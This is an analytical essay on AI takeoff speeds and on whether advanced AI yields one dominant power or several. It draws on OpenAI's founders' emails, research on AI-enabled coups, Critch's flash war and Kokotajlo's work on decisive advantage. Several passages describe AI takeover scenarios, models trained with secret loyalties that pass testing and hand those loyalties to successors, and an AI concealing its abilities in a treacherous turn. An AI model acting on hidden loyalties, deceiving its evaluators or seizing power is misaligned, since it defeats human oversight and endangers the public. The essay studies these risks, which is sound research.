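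Sutskever thought the decisive advance might come suddenly. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to secure an overwhelming hardware advantage, and hoped it could then set the conditions under which AGI first appeared. He clearly thought a leading project might gain extraordinary power, but this is not quite Bostrom's fast takeoff, because he did not predict that AGI would conquer the world within days.

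That autumn the founders negotiated over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that these terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but they thought he might keep it anyway once the company was making real progress. Musk had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed because a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual. They admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after they wrote to him.

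The published court record confirms the email's best-known phrase, "AGI dictatorship", but gives only part of its context. OpenAI (2025) quoted the email in paragraph 35 of its counterclaims against Musk, filed in federal court in California on 9 April 2025. It attributed the email to Sutskever alone, although the full text is signed "Greg & Ilya". Both versions give OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and both warn against a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Between these points, OpenAI left out two sentences in which Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Musk feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and that they shared his fear. In the full email, the phrase therefore describes a danger that the founders saw in anyone who controlled the winning project, not only Musk.

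The emails are imperfect evidence, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish during a legal fight with Musk. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The writers were also negotiating over their own shares and positions, and they admitted that the prospect of financial return had influenced them. But Musk took the stakes just as seriously. A week before the break, he proposed a board that might grow to sixteen members if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", with about a quarter of the influence for himself.

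Brockman's email of January 2018 helps explain why OpenAI's founders worried so much about which people would control AI. He called for more work on AI safety, but he also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve the safety problem, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Someone that optimistic about safety has good reason to ask who will control the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the first superintelligence to bring extraordinary power, but their priorities differ from Brockman's largely because they think alignment is harder.

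### How a small group could seize power

Davidson researched takeoff speeds before he turned to coups, according to the introduction to *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, his interview with Filan (2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Davidson has compared this danger with a takeover by AI. In both cases, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it.

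Coups have always needed human help, because a plotter has to persuade enough soldiers and officials that the plot will succeed. Other large undertakings also depend on cooperation. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems did such work, a leader would need to convince far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could make a coup possible.

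In the simplest case, the AI systems are openly loyal to one leader, as when a government trains its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. The AI only needs to be advanced enough to replace soldiers and police, and the government doesn't need a lead over other countries. This could happen after decades of gradual automation.

The systems might instead have secret loyalties. Someone with access to training could build a model that behaves normally under testing but serves that person when it matters. If the model then helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and ministries and armies may later use those successors. A technological lead would help the person hide the loyalty, because outside auditors with weaker AI would struggle to find it. The danger resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person put the hidden goal there on purpose.

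Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. They might use this AI to hack many military systems at once, then disable them or turn them against the government. With a very large advantage, they might persuade others to hand over power or rapidly build a secret military force. That force may not need to be large, since in several past coups a few battalions seized power by persuading other troops not to intervene. Exclusive access is the route that depends most on an intelligence explosion, since rivals with similar AI could defend themselves. 80,000 Hours cautions that even then, power over one government is not power over the world, though it may be an important step toward it.

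In its profile, 80,000 Hours discusses coups as part of a wider account of how power might become concentrated, and identifies two main forces that could cause this. First, AI could reduce the value of human labour, which would shift income and bargaining power to the owners of capital. Second, an intelligence explosion could give one developer a decisive lead, as in Bostrom's argument, but the developer rather than the AI would end up in control.

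A developer with such a lead might not need a coup, because it could outgrow everyone else. Suppose a company accounts for 1 per cent of world output and grows by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would account for 99 per cent after about 24 years. According to the profile, many complications make this less likely. Governments would also have two decades to notice, or less if the company grew faster.

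Power could also become concentrated without any developer winning outright. In the profile's fictional scenario, Apex AI starts an intelligence explosion in 2029, and its competitors start their own within months. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of nine. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035, systems controlled by Apex and another company filter almost everything the council's members read, and the executives could seize power outright but don't need to. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, also say a dangerous gap in access to AI could open gradually, suddenly through an intelligence explosion, or at once if somebody hacks the systems or takes them by force.

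These arguments refute the simple form of the logical claim. A fast takeoff with a single winner is an equally good reason for research to put preventing a dictatorship first. Putting misalignment first also requires a low estimate of p, or at least one that is low compared with h. A fast takeoff can still support the claim indirectly, since developers who get only one attempt are less likely to succeed. But someone who expects a slow takeoff could be pessimistic about alignment for other reasons and still put it first.

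### Different remedies

Many people who work on AI safety argue that one research programme can't deal with both misaligned systems and ambitious humans, even if the two could seize power in similar ways. Training a system to follow its operator faithfully protects against an AI with its own goals, but it makes the system more useful to an operator who wants to be a dictator. Limiting advanced AI to one secure project might prevent a careless rival from losing control, but it gives the project's leaders more power. Sharing AI widely reduces that concentration of power but makes it more likely that someone careless will lose control. For example, OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind's leader could become a dictator, so they built a competitor, which added another company to the race.

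Some measures help with both misaligned AI and the people who control AI. Audits that look for hidden goals could reveal secret loyalties as well as misalignment, and strong computer security makes it harder for a person or an AI to tamper with training. A system that refused illegal orders from everyone, including its owner, would be less useful to a plotter and still not be free to pursue its own goals. These overlaps weaken the case for postponing work on either danger.

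A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup attempt would make a misaligned takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other humans to control those systems at the same time. If the systems then handed power back to the plotters, this would be good evidence that alignment had worked. Plotters who doubt that their systems would obey them have less reason to rely on them, so fear of misalignment may deter a coup, and progress on alignment would remove that deterrent.

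Some concentration of power might prevent something worse. A sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety. A world under one power could not have a war between great powers. If advanced AI can design cheap weapons capable of killing millions, and many people independently own such AI, one of them might use those weapons, so somebody would need the power to stop others from building such AI. On this view, the few strongest systems should be under broad political control, because spreading them around would be too dangerous.

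80,000 Hours answers that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. It also distinguishes a world where power is already concentrated from the process of getting there. Competitors who expect a single winner have more to lose by coming second, so they may take risks with safety or attack first. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether concentrating power would make the other dangers better or worse overall. The answer depends partly on takeoff. If one developer is bound to pull ahead, the only choice left is how to constrain it. If progress is slow and innovations spread, a government that centralised AI for safety might create a dominant power that would not otherwise have existed.

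## Does slow takeoff mean many powers, and fast takeoff one?

The takeoff explanation links the speed of takeoff to the number of powers that result. If the two are closely linked, a researcher who stops expecting a fast takeoff should also stop expecting a single winner, and should start to worry about war and competition among several. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) treats speed and number as separate questions, sorting futures by whether takeoff is slow or fast and by whether it produces one AI-enabled superpower or several. He then tells stories of human extinction in futures with several powers, under both slow and fast takeoff. He leaves the one-power half of his table empty because it is outside his subject, but Bostrom described a fast takeoff with one winner, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft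 takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described a slow takeoff with one winner.

| | One dominant power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** (years) | The leading project keeps its discoveries secret for several years, until it could take over the world (Kokotajlo) | Competing companies automate themselves until humans can no longer control the economy (Critch's "production web") |
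| **Fast takeoff** (days to months) | One AI becomes superintelligent within days, while its closest rival is still months behind (Bostrom) | Two states use AI to guard against attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone (Critch's "flash war") |

### A fast takeoff with several powers

In the flash war, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to retaliate automatically, with all-out annihilation, if it detects an attack. Then A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that nobody survives. In another version of Critch's story, humans make the decision to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so if the system reports an attack, so a false report has the same result.

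More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, and Critch accepts that one could call it an accident. But the error is fatal only because each side responds to the threat of destruction by threatening the other with destruction. He calls these patterns robust agent-agnostic processes because they tend to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out each step, and he thinks they can arise at any speed. A slow war would give peacemakers more time, but it could still kill everyone if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

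The flash war shows how several powers could quickly meet disaster, but it doesn't explain why two countries would stay about equally capable through a fast takeoff. Critch doesn't say how long the takeoff lasts, and neither country needs a superintelligence in the scenario. For both to stay in contention, the leader's head start must be short compared with the time capability takes to double. For example, if capability doubles every month, a one-day lead makes the leader only about 2 per cent more capable. Spies or shared suppliers might keep the lead that short.

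Critch also suggests that competition could cause fast growth. In an economy with many AI-run organisations, those that produce and trade fastest would displace the others. He therefore thinks that factories that build more factories may be more likely to spread across the Earth within months if there are several powers than if there is one. If so, the presence of many powers would be a reason to expect a faster takeoff, although fast takeoff is usually associated with a single power.

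### A slow takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo assumed, as Christiano had suggested, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more, whether or not it chose to use that advantage. He was answering an objection he had often heard, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of a lone AI pulling ahead was unrealistic. On the opposing view, growth would be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and many projects would share it through trade and theft, so none would get far enough ahead to win.

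Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He imagined rating countries like chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Warships, for example, changed so quickly after 1850 that one ship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type. By his estimate, then, a 30-year lead would at times have been enough to conquer the world, but no country got one because the great powers stayed close enough to hold each other in check.

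If change is 10 times faster, 30 years of progress take 3 years, and if it is 100 times faster, they take about 110 days. Kokotajlo thought an AI project might plausibly gain a lead of that size. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, keeping their own discoveries secret while still using public research. The front-runner begins a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50. The lead reaches the 30 years he needs only if change is at least 60 times faster.

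One objection is that rivals would steal or copy the leader's work. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed. Kokotajlo replied that a single project's secrets are much easier to keep than a whole economy's. He also expected spying to speed up much less than research, since spies would still be people infiltrating human institutions. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. His reply depends on AI companies being able to keep secrets. Kokotajlo has since told Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably already infiltrated those companies.

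A project that sells nothing might also run out of money and fall behind competitors that trade. But Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and survived because its parent company covered its losses. Rivals might form a coalition against the leader, but he expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. And if a coalition succeeded, it could become the dominant power.

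Kokotajlo later found a more serious error, which he says none of his critics had caught. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 30 a year, so they are three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rivals discover 300 ideas a year and can close the gap in under four months. The leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

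How much a lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what would happen if each project relied entirely on its own discoveries. If instead 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The argument that a fast takeoff turns a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage has the same problem, because it assumes the lead will still be a few months long once progress has sped up.

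Kokotajlo thought a single winner could emerge even from a slow takeoff. He thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still believed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it.

Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. The historical comparison is weaker for companies because its 30-year figure comes from whole countries with their own armies and industries, and a company would start with far less. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of the American government without a war, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company. Small groups have often captured larger ones,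 but whether a company could do this depends on how well the government resists capture, and we can infer little about that from takeoff speed.

### What decides the number of powers

Continuity might be a better guide than speed to how many powers emerge. Barnett argues in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that whether a single project suddenly gets far ahead matters more for strategy than how long the takeoff lasts.

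Without a sudden jump in capabilities, a single project loses one of the main ways it could outclass everybody else. But Barnett warns that large differences in power can still develop. Continuous progress at the frontier doesn't guarantee that everybody has access to it. Rifles, for example, improved a little each decade, yet the countries rich enough to manufacture them gained a large advantage over those that were not.

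The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein approach the question through the timing of an attack. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, they begin with two AI systems that both seek power. The leader plans an attack that would permanently disable the other, and the laggard prepares a defence. Both take equally long to complete their takeoff, but the laggard starts later. The leader wins if its attack comes before the laggard's defence is ready:

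takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so in this model the number of surviving powers depends only on whether the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence together. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the laggard is 15 days behind. The laggard finishes its defence 18 days after the leader's takeoff ends, before the attack is ready, so both systems survive. If the laggard is 60 days behind, the leader strikes a month before the defence is ready.

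Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then consider what would change these times. More projects would probably shorten the lag, while unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen it, so continuity matters even though speed does not. In computer security, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's system, the flaws will probably differ, and the attacker can use the one the defender missed. The advantage may move to a defender with enough resources to find and repair nearly all the flaws. Adding rivals also favours defence, because the leader has to disable each of them in time. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, since someone else may be about to attack.

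Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's result about takeoff speed is too strong because it follows from how they set up the model. They treat the lag between the leader and the laggard as a fixed length of time, but if everyone can use public research, the lag may shrink as progress speeds up. They also assume that the laggard cannot begin its defence until its own takeoff is over, but in a takeoff lasting ten years, governments and weaker AI systems could start building defences long before then. In the model, an attack's success does not depend on how much more capable the attacker is, and they acknowledge that if it did, the course of the takeoff would matter. They also leave out bargaining, which could let both systems survive even when the leader is able to win. The model is still useful because it isolates whether the leader can act before its rivals can protect themselves, a question that tends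 to be missed in arguments about speed.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with several powers. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably wouldn't share them, but about a tenth of a large population of AIs would. The argument holds only if the systems rarely fight. In Critch's flash war, the disaster is possible only because there are two powers.

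### How close the leading developers are

In late 2026 the best public models from different companies were close together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of overall capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A month later, Parekh (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic a model score of 174 each in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*.

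Which company leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering.

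Followers were months behind the leading AI models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match earlier scores by proprietary frontier models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for attack and defence. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in that field.

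These figures count against the idea that one developer had already left the rest behind, but they don't show that the race will stay close. A 93-day gap is only slightly shorter than the 110 days that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive if change became 100 times faster. It would also be a long lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model if an attack took a week to prepare. The danger depends on whether the gap shrinks as progress speeds up, which a ranking of current models can't show.

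Public rankings also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) compares the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public, using a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. Astra raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

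An internal model that is far ahead of the public ones isn't necessarily ahead of a rival's internal model. If OpenAI and Anthropic both hold back their best systems, the gap between those systems could be wider or narrower than the public one, and it may become harder to judge. According to Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*), employees at both companies fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

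Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days first. Outsiders could then see how far ahead each company was before it used its lead to build the next model, and public comparisons would be more informative than they are now.

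### How much a view on speed reveals

Takeoff speed matters because a head start of a few months is a much bigger advantage in a takeoff of days than in one of decades. But in takeoffs of months or a few years, which many researchers now discuss, whether one power or many emerge depends more on how quickly ideas spread, how much of the research one project does, and whether defenders can act in time.

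Researchers' views suggest that takeoff speed is only loosely connected to the number of powers that emerge. Hanson modelled an economy that doubles within months but didn't expect one project to outgrow the world. Critch declined to say how fast his economic stories might unfold, but thought several independent actors were particularly plausible at any speed. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slow takeoff and still saw a substantial chance of a single winner. He also said his main worry was an unaligned AI taking over from inside the leading project, so accepting a slower takeoff gave him little reason to stop putting misalignment first.

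A researcher's move from "fast" to "slow" is therefore weak evidence that they stopped expecting one dominant power. A move toward continuous progress is somewhat better evidence, because continuous progress has no sudden jump, but Barnett's rifle example shows that one side can still get far ahead. To tell whether a change of mind about takeoff led someone to take up the dangers of a world with many powers, we need to know what they said about the leader's advantage as well as how long they expected takeoff to last.

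## How did beliefs about takeoff change between 2008 and 2026?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in 2008 and disagreed about the length and shape of takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. He also expected a jump, arguing that a system able to rewrite its own mind would either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

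In 2013 Yudkowsky added an argument about speed alone. Engineers at the time took about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason such minds would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump, since the minds could have reached that speed in small steps.

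Bostrom's *Superintelligence* left more open in 2014. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable, but he described several shorter routes without settling on one. In one, programmers lack a single insight for a long time, and when somebody finds it, AI leaps from below human level to far above it. In others, several projects advance together. His argument that one system would take control was still strongest if AI made such a jump, and nobody had yet written out an alternative in similar detail. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano raised their doubts mainly in the online reading group on his book.

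### The case against a jump

Both published their arguments at greater length in February 2018. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. It argues that a slightly worse AI should come first, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that this AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time a superhuman one arrives, and the superhuman one will have to compete with them.

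Christiano supported this with an economic argument. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. Investors have a strong incentive to take such opportunities, so a large one should not last long.

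The best counterexample he knew was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build power stations, which suggests that a small improvement in design can produce an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers will be looking for such changes. Astral Codex Ten compares this with a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales jump when it finally sets one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

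Christiano's claim is about continuity, but he stated it as a test of speed, which is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. He also thought an intelligence explosion very likely, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. He was therefore a gradualist only compared with Yudkowsky.

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to lead, reviewed the case for a sudden jump in AI progress in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The researchers first looked at the history of other technologies and found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare. They had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases. They then asked whether anything about AI made a jump more likely than usual, and found none of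 the arguments convincing, though they considered the question open. The review did not forecast how long takeoff would last.

One of these arguments is that developers can copy software cheaply, so the first human-level AI could become a million human-level AIs almost at once. AI Impacts answered that all software is cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would cause a jump only if the first human-level system were already far better than the software it replaced.

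Another argument is that a system has to match humans at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it will be far better than humans at some parts. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they arrive. AI Impacts replied that new technology usually helps people with part of a job long before it takes over the whole job, and that one kind of process often replaces another without any large jump.

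The review took the intelligence explosion more seriously but did not count it as a strict discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It also noted that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world. It said the case would be stronger with a specific reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or with a quantitative model in which it was.

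Grace (2018) wrote that her review, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, came out of a debate about whether a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world. She thought this could happen without any sudden jump but was less likely that way, so she did connect jumps with a single winner, as the takeoff explanation supposes. But she had already questioned Bostrom's feedback argument in 2014, so the review doesn't record a change in her own view. It did influence others, including a reader who commented on the forum copy of the post and reported a strong move toward continuous takeoff "from a position of ignorance". That reader had no earlier belief in a jump to give up.

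The following year Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there would be a single system at all. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future in which people automate one task after another with specialised AI services. To build a better translation program, a company might use one service to collect text, another to design the model and a third to test it. None would need goals beyond its own task. Such services could also automate AI research, and together they could reach superhuman ability at every task without anyone building a superhuman agent.

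Drexler's model is compatible with very rapid progress, because automated research could improve AI services just as quickly as Yudkowsky's program could improve itself. But where Yudkowsky pictures one agent improving and ending up with the power, Drexler pictures improvement across a whole industry, so anyone who built a powerful agent would have to contend with the services that already existed. The model's weakness is that customers may prefer agents, since handing a whole project to one system is easier than coordinating a dozen. AI developers now sell agents that do long tasks with little supervision.

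### A change of argument or a loss of confidence?

By 2019 the reasons people gave for working on AI risk had become more varied. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared them with the argument in *Superintelligence*. He found that the book treated alignment as the source of the danger, assumed a discontinuous jump in capability, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. The jump was crucial because it allowed one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, prevented developers from solving alignment by trial and error, and made a treacherous turn likely.

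Later arguments dropped one or more of these parts. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if people deployed misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they left it unclear whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Other writers also dropped the alignment problem and worried about misuse, great-power war, or competition that wears away what people value. None of these dangers depends on a jump, but few would be existential.

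He also complained that the newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them actually motivated people. One person might prioritise AI because they expect a jump. Another might have reasons unrelated to jumps, and a third might doubt that a jump will happen but see no better way to influence the long-term future. Evidence against jumps should change only the first person's priorities. Adamczewski's classification is therefore good evidence that published arguments changed, but weak evidence about why anyone's priorities changed.

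Sammy Martin, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2020 that the change was smaller than it looked. He was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had said in an interview that many prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments, but Martin's reply applies to Adamczewski too. Martin argued that researchers had kept their basic assumptions and had only become less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous.

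Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano all accepted that an AI better than humans at every relevant task would set off an intelligence explosion. They disagreed about what would happen in the years before such a system exists. In Bostrom's graph of takeoff, progress is modest until AI reaches human level and then abruptly speeds up. Martin added a second curve to the graph, which accelerates steadily before human level and ends up almost as steep. The second curve also reaches superintelligence sooner, because AI would start helping with research earlier.

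Martin is right that someone can expect continuous progress and still believe in an intelligence explosion. But much of Bostrom's case depended on the years they disagreed about. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who became modestly less confident in a jump could lose much of their reason to expect a single winner, even if their other beliefs stayed the same.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

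Yudkowsky was still confident of a fast takeoff in September 2021, when he went through *Takeoff Speeds* almost line by line in an online chat and then discussed it with Christiano. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, without ever doubling within four years.

He gave two reasons why AI might have little economic effect even if its abilities grew smoothly. Regulators could delay useful products for years, but an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would not wait for their approval, so self-driving cars might still be rare when it acted. An AI might also hide its abilities, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, until it could conceal all of its plans rather than 95 per cent of them. A small improvement in ability could then produce a sudden change in behaviour.

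He also rejected the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces an average of 1.001 new neutrons behaves very differently from one in which it produces 0.999, though the difference in design may be tiny. He thought progress would always look smooth on some measure in hindsight, but that nobody might have been able to use that measure to predict the catastrophe.

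Christiano answered that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. A simple formula shows what is at stake. If AI instantly does a fraction f of the work in AI research, and humans do the rest at their old pace, research goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. At 50 per cent it goes twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. This supports Christiano, because research has already sped up considerably before humans drop out of it. But it also shows how alarming a smooth process can be, since the last few per cent make more difference than everything before them. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross that final stretch in a month or perhaps an hour. Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano here, on the grounds that a huge cliff just out of sight needs more evidence than a slope that continues as before.

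Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano persuaded the other, and Christiano didn't win over everyone who followed the exchange. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of his slow takeoff fell by about 4 points, to 69 per cent. The two men had trouble finding a prediction on which they differed, because both expected steady growth until shortly before the end. Months later they made a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought AI was somewhat more likely to win within a few years than Christiano did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, though AI can improve at mathematics faster than expected without making the kind of jump he had in mind.

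Astral Codex Ten also concluded that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should concentrate on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies. The takeoff explanation attributes similar reasoning to researchers. But a continuous takeoff supports that conclusion only if it also leaves governments enough time to act.

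### Rapid takeoff without the jump

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supplied the kind of quantitative model of feedback that AI Impacts had asked for. The model assumes that AGI could have been trained with the methods of 2020, given enough computing power. The report defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. In the model, companies approach AGI by spending more, buying better chips and finding more efficient algorithms. As they do, AI takes over more of the work, including improving chips and algorithms, and progress speeds up.

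According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. For example, if AI that could do all jobs needed 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI that could do 20 per cent of them, and that power grew tenfold every year, the transition would take four years. If AI's help raised the growth to thirtyfold in the second year and a hundredfold in the third, the transition would take less than three.

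Astral Codex Ten, whose author had previously called this kind of takeoff slow, compared it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's result seriously challenges anyone who found continuity reassuring. But it can't settle whether progress will be continuous, because Davidson built the model on the assumption that capabilities rise smoothly with computing power and better algorithms. If general intelligence depends on a missing insight, as Yudkowsky believed in 2008, the model doesn't apply.

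Davidson later joined Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and in 2025 he and his colleagues analysed what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They distinguished three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software; in the second, it also designs better chips; and in the third, it also builds the factories and power stations that chips depend on. The software loop is the fastest because it doesn't require building anything physical. It is also the most likely to leave one company or country far ahead, since a company could run it inside its own data centres, whereas building factories involves suppliers all over the world.

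Davidson and Tom Houlden, also at Forethought, gave about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates rest on judgements about quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much harder new algorithms become to find. Either outcome would be much slower than the older picture of a program becoming superintelligent over a weekend, but much faster than an industrial revolution spread over decades.

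*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, turned similar ideas into a month-by-month story. A leading American company uses each generation of AI to help build the next. By March 2027, its AI can do all of the company's coding. By September, the company's algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. A Chinese rival follows a few months behind. The takeoff is fast by almost any standard, but people use, test and argue about a series of systems along the way, and the government has time to get involved.

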